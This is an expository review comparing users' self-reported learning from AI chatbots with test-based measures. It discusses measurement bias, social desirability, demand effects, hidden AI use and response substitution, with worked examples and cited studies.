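# Do users' own reports show what they learned from an AI chatbot? Self-report and behavioural measures compared

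## What would a measure have to do to track a change in understanding?

Many people now learn about a subject by asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes note in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. To find out whether these conversations improve understanding, researchers can ask users, or give them a task and score it. Asking adds only one line to a survey, while a test needs a set of questions, someone to score the answers, and users willing to take it. Tests are still worth using because their results often disagree with what users report.

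An epistemic effect is a change that a conversation causes in what a person knows, understands or believes, or in how well their confidence fits the facts. Reported gain is how much the person says they learned. Measured gain is the change in their answers or actions on a task that somebody else scores.

### What a person may have gained

"Learning" covers several changes, and a conversation can produce some of them without the others. Someone who spends half an hour asking a chatbot about CRISPR, a method of editing genes, may afterwards recall a fact, such as that the enzyme that cuts the DNA is usually Cas9. She may be able to explain the mechanism, in which a short strand of RNA leads the enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA, the enzyme cuts there, and the cell's repair of the cut changes the gene. She may be able to apply this to a case the conversation didn't cover, and work out that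 if the same stretch appears in two places in the genome, the enzyme may cut both. She may have dropped a false belief, such as that editing a patient's blood cells changes what the patient's children inherit. She may also have a better idea of what she still doesn't know.

People can easily learn more about a subject without getting better at judging where their knowledge stops. Suppose that before the conversation a user gets four questions out of ten right and puts her chance of being right at 40 percent on each. Afterwards she gets six right and is 90 percent sure of every answer. She knows more, but her calibration, the fit between how confident she is and how often she is right, is much worse. If a researcher only asks her how much she learned, she has to decide which of these changes counts.

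The timing of the measurement and the help the person has at that moment also matter. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on instruction, describes long-term learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer to new situations. During a lesson, a teacher can see performance, which the review calls an often unreliable index of that change. A chatbot widens the gap between performance and learning because it can do the task itself.

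Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR) and write an essay on it, and allowed a randomly chosen half to use AI. Among the AI users, 9 percent mostly had the chatbot do the writing. Graders scored their essays 1.50 standard deviations above those of the students without AI, but 0.14 standard deviations below a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. This group was only a handful of students, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the first essay measured assisted performance, which is how well a person does while the AI is available. To measure understanding, a researcher needs an unaided test, which the person takes after the conversation without AI or any other source.

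### Ways of asking and ways of testing

Most of the items below paraphrase ones that Contractor and Reyes used. The change question comes from *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (2026), which surveyed students about a feedback system called NAILA. The test question and the later choice are invented.

| Kind of measure | Example item |
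|---|---|
| Self-report: rating of present knowledge | Rate your knowledge from 0 ("I know nothing about this topic") to 10 ("I am an expert") |
| Self-report: change question | "Overall, NAILA helped me to learn better" (agree or disagree) |
| Self-report: predicted test score | How many of the ten questions did you get right? |
| Self-report: counterfactual question | How many would you have got right without AI? |
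| Self-report: satisfaction | How helpful was the AI for this task? |
| Behaviour: unaided test | Which molecule leads Cas9 to the place where it cuts? |
| Behaviour: written explanation | Analyse the main barriers to scaling up carbon capture and argue which is the most critical |
| Behaviour: later choice | A week on, the person picks one of two articles on gene editing to send to a friend; one repeats an error that the conversation had cleared up |

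The self-report items involve different judgements. A rating of present knowledge gives only a level, so the researcher needs an earlier rating to calculate a gain. To answer a change question, respondents must compare what they know now with what they remember knowing before. Agreeing that NAILA helped also requires some idea of how much they would have learned without it.

The NAILA survey measures perceived learning by averaging five items: confidence in explaining the subject, practical skill, expected memory, critical thinking and learning overall. A student whose confidence rose but whose skill did not can get the same score as a student with the opposite experience. Satisfaction is an even less precise measure of learning. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 88 percent of AI users called the AI somewhat or very helpful, which could mean that it taught them something or that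 it spared them the work of writing an essay.

A predicted score has a modest advantage over a rating such as "somewhat helpful" because it is in the same units as the test. Subtracting the real score from the predicted one gives the error as a number of questions.

### Reliability, validity, and why neither measure is the truth

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. In *Test Reliability*, Livingston (2018) describes the reliability of test scores as consistency across occasions, editions of the test and scorers. Validity is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it, so in educational testing it is usually considered a property of an interpretation of the scores. For example, the same 0–10 rating might support the conclusion that a student feels ready for an exam but not the conclusion that the student would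 pass it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a blunter definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. This causal definition is more useful for changes in understanding. To track such a change, a measure has to change because understanding changed, and stay the same when understanding has not changed. Students with AI access in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes also rated the task 11 percent more enjoyable. If enjoyment raises ratings of knowledge, those ratings could rise alongside understanding in some samples without tracking it.

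A measure can be reliable without tracking changes in understanding. Someone who rates their understanding 8 out of 10 for every topic, every day, is perfectly consistent, but the ratings don't show what they know. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, make the general point that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. They add that stable differences in bias can even raise a reliability coefficient if the calculation counts them as true differences between people. A questionnaire on which some people habitually overrate themselves and others underrate themselves may therefore appear highly reliable.

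A test only samples what a person knows, so its result is not the truth that a self-report distorts. Lee and Harris describe a person's answers as a sample from which the tester infers knowledge that nobody can observe directly. Even the "true score" of test theory is defined as the average a person would get over many repetitions of the testing procedure. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, from the American Educational Research Association's standards for testing, likewise treats what a person does on a test as a sample from a domain of similar tasks, and counts variation between versions of the test, or between graders, as error.

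Contractor and Reyes gave five multiple-choice questions right after the study session, so each question was worth 20 percentage points. Students with AI access scored 7.2 points higher on average, or about a third of a question. Many students would have scored differently on five other questions. Averaging across 200 students removes most of this chance variation, but some of the error may not have been random, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for 17 to 22 percent of the advantage.

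In a self-report, a person estimates her own understanding. She has information that a five-question test can't capture. For example, she may know that she followed the part about DNA repair and skipped the part about ethics. But she also has to judge how much there is to know, which is hard for someone new to the subject.

Asking people how good they are at such judgements gives only limited evidence of their actual skill. *Evaluating metacognitive self-reports* (Craig, Hale and colleagues, 2020) analysed 37 studies that compared questionnaires about metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking and learning) with behaviour on tasks. The two broad scores, for knowledge and for regulation of one's own thinking, did not relate adequately to the behaviour, although narrower subscales correlated strongly with it.

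### Ranking people, giving the average, comparing conditions

Write a person's reported gain as the true gain plus two kinds of error:

$$R_i = T_i + B_i + e_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the gain that person $i$ reports and $T_i$ is their actual gain. $B_i$ is bias, the part of the error that tends in one direction, for instance because people want to look good (social desirability bias) or to give the researcher the result they think is wanted (a demand effect). $e_i$ is noise, which averages to zero over many people. The equation assumes that reported and actual gains are on the same scale. It also applies to a test, which has its own bias and noise.

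Whether $B_i$ does any harm depends on what the researcher wants the reports for. To rank people by how much they learned, bias can be enormous so long as it is about the same for everyone. To state the average gain, the biases have to average out near zero, and it doesn't matter if individuals are wildly wrong in both directions. To compare two conditions, say chatting and reading, the average bias has to be the same in both:

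$$\bar R_{chat} - \bar R_{read} = (\bar T_{chat} - \bar T_{read}) + (\bar B_{chat} - \bar B_{read})$$

with the bar marking a group average, and the noise gone.

An invented example shows how badly these can come apart. People who chat with an AI about a topic truly gain 10 points on average, and people who read about it truly gain 14. Everyone overshoots when reporting, the chatters by 12 points and the readers by 4. Put three people in each group:

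| Condition | True gains | Average | Reported gains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 17, 22, 27 | 22 |
| Reading | 9, 14, 19 | 14 | 13, 18, 23 | 18 |

Within each group, the reports rank people perfectly, but both averages are too high. The overestimate is 8 points larger for chatting than for reading, so the reports put chatting 4 points ahead when reading is actually 4 points ahead.

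The usual check would not catch this problem. Across all six people, the correlation between reported and true gains is about 0.61, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Many researchers would take that as decent evidence that the reports work. A larger sample would not help either, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. With a hundred thousand users, the reported gains would still be 22 and 18, only measured more precisely.

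Self-reports can be accurate for one purpose and wrong for another. If both groups had overestimated by 12, they would have reported averages of 22 and 26, which are far too high, but the difference between the groups would still be correct. If the three chatters had reported 15, 10 and 5, their average would be correct but their ranking would be reversed.

Studies have found problems with each of these uses. For ranking, *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that both asked people how much they knew about AI and tested them on it. Self-ratings and test scores correlated at .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). In one of the three studies, with 514 adults, the test correlated at .58 with another knowledge test and at .04 with the self-ratings. All three studies come from a single research programme, and they measured general knowledge of AI at one moment, not a gain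 after a conversation.

Average self-reports can rise with learning and still be inaccurate. Among the students without AI in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, self-rated knowledge rose from 1.56 to 4.79 out of 10 over the session, while test scores rose from 30.6 to 56.3 percent. A week later, students guessed that they had got about 37 or 38 percent of a second test right, but the actual average was 51.2 percent, so on average they underestimated their scores.

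The ratings in that experiment did not reflect the difference in test scores between the two groups. The AI group scored 7.2 points higher on the first test. If a rating point had corresponded to the same number of test points in both groups, the AI group's ratings should have been roughly 0.9 higher. They were 0.10 lower, a difference that Contractor and Reyes could not distinguish from zero.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found something closer to the invented example. They randomly assigned 85 people to four versions of a chatbot and had them study an academic concept for a few minutes. Users of the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3 on a written answer. Users of a version built around self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36.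 Both gaps are uncertain, with only about twenty people per version. Eleftheriou and colleagues also call the self-explanation group the best calibrated, but this is less certain because it requires converting ratings into marks, and a 4 on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily equal 80 percent of the marks. Seeing that the group with lower ratings scored higher requires no such conversion.

Research on medical trials shows that the bias from measurement error depends partly on whether the error differs between groups. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, took a trial in which iron supplements raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre over placebo and simulated less accurate blood tests. Random error left the estimated effect correct on average but raised the chance of missing it from about 20 to 38 percent. A test that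 read 5 percent high in both groups raised the estimate to 7.2, while one that read 5 percent high only in the iron group raised it to 13.3. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* similarly reports that, in trials that rely on what people say they ate, error that differs between treatment groups biases the estimated effect more than error that differs between the start and the follow-up.

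A researcher who knows the overshoots can subtract them to recover the true gains (22 − 12 = 10 and 18 − 4 = 14). Nab and colleagues show how to estimate such corrections from a smaller sample of people who provide both measures. If the error differs by group, that sample has to include both treatments, which here would mean testing some chatters and some readers. Reusing a correction from an older study is riskier because, in the notation of *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019), the error can differ between the validation study and the trial as well as between treatment groups. An overshoot of 12 points for one chatbot and topic may be 5 or 20 for another.

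## Do users say they learned more than they believe they did?

Suppose a student thinks she learned a little from half an hour with a chatbot, say 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, but reports 7. Another student also reports 7 and believes it, although he learned almost nothing. Their answers look identical in the data, but they need different remedies. A more private questionnaire might lead the first student to report 4, but it would not change the second student's answer, because he already reports what he believes.

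Survey researchers separate these errors by dividing the process of answering a question into four steps. To answer "How much did you learn from the chatbot?", the first student works out what the question means (does "learn" include facts she could easily look up again?), recalls the conversation, judges that she learned a little, and turns that judgement into a number. At this last step she can also change her answer, which Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, calls editing. Editing comes after recall and judgement, so it adds to any errors people have already made. Yan notes that it is sometimes automatic, so the student who ticked 7 may not think she is lying.

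Memory errors arise at the earlier steps, as does response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one asked. Social desirability bias arises at the last step, when people have an answer but give one that makes them look better.

### Wanting to look good

In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed research on topics such as drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour. They concluded that misreporting is quite common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with third parties. How much they edit depends on the survey's design and whether they have anything embarrassing to report.

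The figures Yan collects show how much the topic matters. In one comparison, reports of having used cocaine were 1.81 times as common when people entered their answers into a computer as when they told an interviewer. Reports of having smoked 100 cigarettes, which few people would bother to hide, were only 1.08 times as common by text message as in telephone interviews. The same pressure affects answers about education. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2010) compared university graduates' answers about their academic record with the university's files, and found the answers more accurate on the web than by telephone.

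People play down what others frown on and exaggerate what others admire, such as voting and exercise. Learning is also admired, so users would be expected to overstate it. But a question about learning from a chatbot is much less sensitive than one about cocaine. Tourangeau and Yan say a question can be sensitive because it is intrusive, because the answer could do harm if it got out, or because one answer is more respectable than another. Only the last reason applies to an anonymous chatbot user, and only weakly, because someone who learned nothing can blame the chatbot. A student whose teacher will read the answers has more reason to exaggerate.

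*The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), on surveys of racial attitudes, hypothesises that social desirability bias occurs only when respondents strongly want approval, lack privacy, and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable. If that is right, an anonymous online questionnaire should remove most of the bias, even when it is obvious that "I learned a lot" is the desirable answer.

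Researchers disagree about how serious a problem social desirability bias is in surveys. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) call it a pervasive threat to survey data. According to Poliscidata's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, Graeme Blair and colleagues analysed thirty years of list experiments, which hide each person's answer to the sensitive question, and found that the bias was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. Those experiments dealt with political topics, many of them more sensitive than whether a chatbot explained gene editing well.

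A list experiment would work for learning too. One randomly assigned group sees a list of harmless statements and says how many are true of them, but not which. The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people the extra statement applies to. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, gives a real case in which averages of 1.95 and 2.37 implied that 42 percent of respondents would be upset by a black family moving in next door.

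In a chatbot study, the extra statement could be "I learned almost nothing from the chatbot". Suppose users agreed with an average of 1.80 statements when the list left it out and 2.10 when the list included it. This implies that 30 percent agreed with the extra statement. If only 18 percent agreed with it when it stood alone, then 12 percent of users would have hidden that belief when asked directly. The method needs a large sample and can't show which individuals did so.

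Even modest exaggeration can distort comparisons between chatbots, because the users who think they learned least have the most reason to exaggerate. If everyone who used one chatbot privately rates their learning 3 but reports 5, and everyone who used another privately rates it 7 and reports 7, a four-point difference in belief becomes a two-point difference in the reports. Such exaggeration raises the average rating and makes a poor chatbot look closer to a good one.

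### Hiding the chatbot

Users also have a reason to give the chatbot too little credit, since many students don't want to admit using one. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, note that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, on the theory that people will attribute to others what they won't admit about themselves. The students reported considerably more use by their peers than by themselves.

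The difference was about 30 points, but concealment may not explain all of it. KQED, a public broadcaster, points out that the students may have underreported their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both. Kale, one of the researchers, suspects shame, because students don't want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. Questions about peers can't settle this alone, since a student may sincerely believe that everyone else uses AI more. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) avoids this problem by studying chatbot cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to guess about other people.

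Whether users feel pressure to overstate or understate what they learned depends on who will hear their answer. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that workers might overreport their AI use if their employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. Similarly, a worker who has just finished a company course on AI has reason to say that the chatbot taught her a lot, while a student writing an essay has reason to say that she already understood most of it.

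Hidden use also distorts comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose users of a chatbot gain 10 points on a test and non-users gain 4, but a third of the people who say they don't use it actually do. The supposed non-users then gain 6 points on average, and the apparent benefit of the chatbot falls from 6 points to 4, even though every test score is accurate. Experiments that assign people to a chatbot and log the conversations don't depend on people admitting that they used one.

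### Wanting to please the researcher

Demand effects occur when participants try to produce the result they think the researcher wants. These effects can push answers in the same direction as social desirability bias, but they can also push against it. A student who thinks the researcher wants to expose the harms of AI may report learning little, even though reporting more would make the student look better.

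To help a researcher in this way, participants must guess the hypothesis, want to support it, and know which answer supports it. This is difficult in an experiment that compares two groups, because each person sees only one condition. If the question is instead about change, such as "How much did the chatbot improve your understanding?", participants can easily tell which answer counts as success without knowing about the other group. The EGAP guide raises a similar concern about asking people directly how information affected their views, and recommends comparing randomly assigned groups instead.

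Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants act on what they know about the researchers' expectations. They repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news articles, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an article from an outlet friendly to their party. Some participants received no hint, some learned what the study was about, and some read the hypothesis. In another version, some participants read that the researchers expected the opposite result.

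Without a hint, about a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards. Telling them the hypothesis raised this share, by up to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys, but did not increase the effects the experiments measured. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one effect by 14 points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in the samples from a commercial survey company.

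They also estimated how much demand could add to the average effect in a bad case. People who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment without help showed an effect about 6 percentage points larger in the next one, though that difference could easily be chance. If it was entirely due to demand, and 38 percent of participants were such guessers, demand would add about 0.06 × 0.38, or 2 to 3 percentage points. That would matter in a study of small effects but not in most others.

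A less comforting explanation of these results is that participants weren't paying attention. Many could not pick out the hypothesis even after reading it, and the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays an argument by a researcher named Sood that this inattention is why demand effects fail to appear. Someone answering a question about a half-hour conversation they had with a chatbot may be much more alert than someone clicking through a survey on foreign policy.

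### Putting bounds on the effect

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took a different approach and created demand on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they used eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. They told some participants that they expected people with these instructions to give or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. Stronger versions began "You will do us a favor if".

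The method assumes that asking people to do more does not make them do less on average, and that the request is at least as informative as any hints already in the study. If both assumptions hold, the behaviour people would have shown without any wish to please lies between that of the "less" group and that of the "more" group. The first assumption held up well. When people did a task twice, the second time with a request for a favour, about 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't move, and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction. Nobody can test the second assumption directly, because nobody observes how people behave without any wish to please.

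For a comparison of two groups, the lower bound takes the least favourable combination and the upper bound the most favourable:

$$\text{lower} = R^{-}_{chat} - R^{+}_{read} \qquad \text{upper} = R^{+}_{chat} - R^{-}_{read}$$

Here $R^{+}$ is the average rating after a request for higher ratings, and $R^{-}$ the average after a request for lower ones. Take an invented study in which people chat or read about gene editing and then rate how much they learned from 0 to 10:

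| Group | No request | "We expect lower" | "We expect higher" | Favour: lower | Favour: higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Reading | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Without any request, chatting leads by 0.8. With the milder wording, the lower bound is 6.6 − 6.2 = 0.4 and the upper bound is 6.9 − 5.9 = 1.0, so demand can't explain the whole lead. With the favour wording, the bounds are 6.1 − 6.6 = −0.5 and 7.3 − 5.4 = 1.9, so we can't tell whether chatting leads at all.

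If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the milder requests move them by 0.15 standard deviations and the favour requests by 0.6, close to the averages of 0.13 and 0.6 that de Quidt and colleagues found across the eleven tasks. They consider the milder wording sufficient for most studies, because an open statement of what the researcher expects is probably a stronger signal than anything participants would pick up from the design. I would worry more about a survey in which a company asks students whether its new AI tutor helped them.

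Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because using the chatbot may reveal the hypothesis to participants. If those who chat think the researcher wants to show that AI works, and those who read don't know what the study is about, the wish to please raises only the chat group's average for reported learning.

The bounds also don't account for sincere mistakes. They enclose the rating people would give if they didn't care what the researcher wanted. If everyone in the chatting group honestly overestimates their learning by 3 points, the whole interval is 3 points too high.

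Most later studies have also found that demand effects are small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used strong requests to push the two conditions of an experiment in opposite directions, as an ill-intentioned researcher might. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four well-known effects, either in a laboratory or with two online participant pools. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no evidence of demand effects in another 2,254 participants. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

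Most of this evidence concerns games, choices and political opinions, whereas people can inflate a rating of their own learning without losing money. The lack of a financial stake may matter less than it seems, because de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that participants responded about equally to experimenters' requests whether the choices involved real money or were hypothetical.

### Trying harder on the test

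Demand effects can raise test scores as well as ratings. Participants can't make themselves know which molecule guides Cas9, but if they want the chatbot to look good, they can read the questions more carefully and spend longer on the hard ones. They can also lower their scores by guessing if they want it to look bad.

In one task used by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, some for a fixed payment and others for an extra cent per 100 points. The milder requests had almost no effect on people receiving the fixed payment. Requests for a favour changed their effort about 3.5 times as much as they changed the effort of people earning the extra cent. The researchers estimated that the wish to please was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points, or a fifth of the incentive.

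Performance on a key-pressing task depends almost entirely on effort, while performance on a knowledge test depends on it much less. Still, many chatbot studies end with a test that has no consequences for participants. Paying both groups for correct answers should leave less room for participants to try harder just to help the researcher.

### When the chatbot collects the rating

Participants in a chatbot study may want to be kind to the chatbot. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than on another computer or on paper.

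Those computers were far less like people than a current chatbot, which writes fluent replies and may have spent the past half hour encouraging the user. This could make users more polite in their answers, but people now use chatbots every day, and familiarity could just as well make them less polite. A researcher could test this by asking a random half of users the learning question in the chat window and the rest the same question on a separate survey page. Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to keep the question out of the chat.

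Expectations cause a different kind of error. Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI system was adapting the task to help them. Those who believed this expected to do better, and still rated their performance more highly afterwards. Kloft and colleagues (2024) told people that an AI would make them worse at a letter-recognition task, but their expectations stayed high, so a warning does not reliably lower expectations.

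These participants may have been reporting what they believed. The error would then arise when they judged their performance, before they edited their answers, so neither anonymity nor the bounding method would remove it. A study that compares a chatbot with a plain textbook has this problem if participants expect more from the chatbot. The comparison would be fairer if the comparison group used another tool that people also expect to help.

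### How much of the error this can explain

For an anonymous online study with neutral wording, this research predicts that users will slightly overstate how much they believe they learned. A reasonable guess, based on results from other kinds of questions, is around 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. If a teacher, an employer or the chatbot's maker openly hopes for a good result, the overstatement could plausibly reach half a standard deviation. Where using AI is embarrassing, users may understate their learning instead.

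The design most vulnerable to exaggeration is one in which a product's developers ask a single group of users how much they learned from it, naming the product in the question. Users can tell which answer is wanted, and there is no comparison group that could cancel out the bias. Adding a rating before the conversation helps measure change, but it also makes clear to participants that the researcher expects a rise. Scott Clifford and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such before-and-after designs are generally safe, but according to *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*, that conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers.

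Ratings of present knowledge are much less likely to be overstated when two randomly assigned groups give them anonymously and away from the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes compared groups in roughly this way. The AI group scored higher on the test, but its ratings did not reflect this. People saying more than they believed can hardly explain that result, because a wish to flatter the AI would have pushed the ratings up. Embarrassment about using the AI could have pushed them down, but it would have had to lower them by about a whole point. If the standard deviation was about 2, that is nearly as large as the shift de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth produced by openly asking for a favour. More likely, most of these students reported what they believed and did not know how much they had learned.

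## Can people tell how much they have changed?

Even an honest student has to estimate how much the chatbot taught her by comparing what she understands now with what she would have understood without the conversation. She can roughly check her current understanding by trying to recall what she knows, but she can only imagine the alternative because she has already had the conversation.

Call her present understanding $Y_1$ and the understanding she would otherwise have had $Y_0$, so that her true gain is $Y_1 - Y_0$. If she misjudges the first by $a$ and the second by $b$, she will sincerely report

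$$(Y_1 + a) - (Y_0 + b) = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (a - b)$$

The error in a user's reported gain is the difference between her error in rating what she understands now and her error in rating what she would have known without the chatbot. If she overrates both by two points, her reported gain is still correct. But if she overrates her present understanding by one point and underrates what she would otherwise have known by two, these small errors add up to a reported gain that is three points too high.

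All this assumes that she does the subtraction. Many people apparently don't.

### Answering a different question

Before Alabama's Senate election in 2017, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely, and among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. This would be response substitution, in which people who are asked how their opinion has changed give their current opinion instead.

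Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting people express the opinion in a separate question. They told survey respondents about a politician or a policy, then asked some of them straight away how the information had changed their view. Others, chosen at random, first stated how much they supported the politician or policy. The extra question reduced the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points, though it should have made little difference if people were already answering the change question as intended. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* gives corrected reductions of 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, who have less party loyalty to express.

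On some topics the difference was much larger. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law, 70 percent of Republicans who went straight to the change question said the list made them more supportive, compared with 30 percent of those who had already stated their support. Each group had only about 40 people, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A student asked "Did the chatbot help you learn about gene editing?" could do the same. She may strongly agree because she wants to say that she understands gene editing, perhaps from a genetics class last year, or that she enjoyed the conversation. Asking her first how much she knows and how much she liked the chatbot would let her express those opinions separately. Graham and Coppock studied political attitudes, so we don't know how much this would improve reports of learning, but two extra questions take little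 time to answer.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Graham and Coppock's remedy is the counterfactual question. A researcher asks people for their present opinion, then asks what they would have answered if they hadn't known the information, and calculates the difference for them. Contractor and Reyes's questions about test scores with and without AI follow the same pattern.

To find out which kind of question works better, the researchers estimated the true effect of the information with randomised experiments. Some people saw the information and others didn't, and everyone gave their present opinion. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect without anyone having to judge their own change. Afterwards, people in each group also imagined how they would have answered if they had been in the other group. A separate random group answered the change question.

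One experiment was about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Few people outside his district had heard of him, so the researchers could control who knew about the accusation. The last two columns of the table show the average effect on support, measured on a seven-point scale.

| | Change question: share saying "less likely" | Counterfactual question | Randomised experiment |
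|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% | −1.07 | −2.01 |

Judging by the change question, the accusation reduced Democrats' support for Cornish. In the experiment, it had no visible effect on Democrats, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway, but it lowered his support among Republicans by two points. The counterfactual question overstated the effect on Democrats and captured only about half of the effect on Republicans, but it correctly showed that Republicans had moved more.

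The change question gave the opposite direction of effect from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, which covered ten pieces of information and two parties. Random guessing would have been wrong in about 10. The counterfactual question was wrong in 3. Some of the true effects were close to zero, where even a good measure will sometimes get the direction wrong. The original article attributed all three counterfactual errors to this, but according to the errata it explains only two. The third is the Democrats' view of Cornish, where people's guesses were clearly below zero (95% interval −0.71 to −0.27) but the experimental estimate was not.

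People also judge the direction of an effect more easily than its size. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as a measure of what people believe about the effect, without claiming that those beliefs are correct.

The two formats can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned one of the formats to each of 5,011 Americans after Donald Trump's 2023 indictment over classified documents. Among people planning to vote in the Republican primary, 43 percent said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him and 16 percent said less likely. Those asked the counterfactual question gave themselves, on average, a 64.1 percent chance of voting for him and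 thought it would have been 65.7 percent without the indictment. A coarse scale that misses small changes cannot fully explain the gap, because respondents could give any number from 0 to 100, and Republicans still reported far fewer favourable changes on this question when a single point counted as a change. Almost everyone had already heard about the indictment, so there was no experiment to show which answer was right.

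Trump's criminal conviction in New York the following year allowed a better check. When the jury reached its verdict on 30 May 2024, the polling company YouGov was partway through re-interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans. Those who had already answered that month's questions could serve as a control group, and those who answered afterwards as a treatment group. Among people who had supported Trump four weeks earlier, about 60 percent of those asked after the verdict said it made them much more likely to vote for him. But the intention to vote for him was 1.5 points higher in this group than among the supporters who answered before the verdict, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

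The counterfactual question also did badly. Before the verdict, about 10 percent of Trump's supporters said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. In interviews just before the verdict, these people were already about 29 points less likely than his other supporters to still support him, and the gap did not grow afterwards. They seem to have been lukewarm supporters who used the question to express how weakly they supported him, which is the same response substitution that the format was designed to prevent.

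The comparison is not quite fair to the counterfactual question. Supporters may have expected a conviction and taken it into account before the verdict, so that the news itself would change little, though this is a weak explanation because the result was the same among those who had not expected one. Supporters were also forecasting their reaction to something that hadn't happened, while a chatbot user looks back on a conversation she has just had. Looking back may be easier, but it has its own difficulties.

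### Rebuilding the past

Few people keep a record of how much they understood last month. The psychologist Michael Ross argued that people reconstruct what they used to be like by starting from how they are now and adjusting if they think that kind of thing changes. For example, someone who thinks her political views are stable will assume she held the same views five years ago, while someone who has just finished a course will assume she was worse at the subject before it.

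This would explain why people sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate how much they have changed. In the research that Graham and Coppock review, people misremember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, but exaggerate how much their personality has improved. The same explanation also makes some of the counterfactual answers ambiguous. When Graham and Coppock asked about 4,000 Americans how a scandal over military aid to Ukraine had affected their support for impeaching Trump, 72 percent gave the same answer with and without the scandal. The scandal may not have changed their support, or they may have assumed that their views on Trump don't change.

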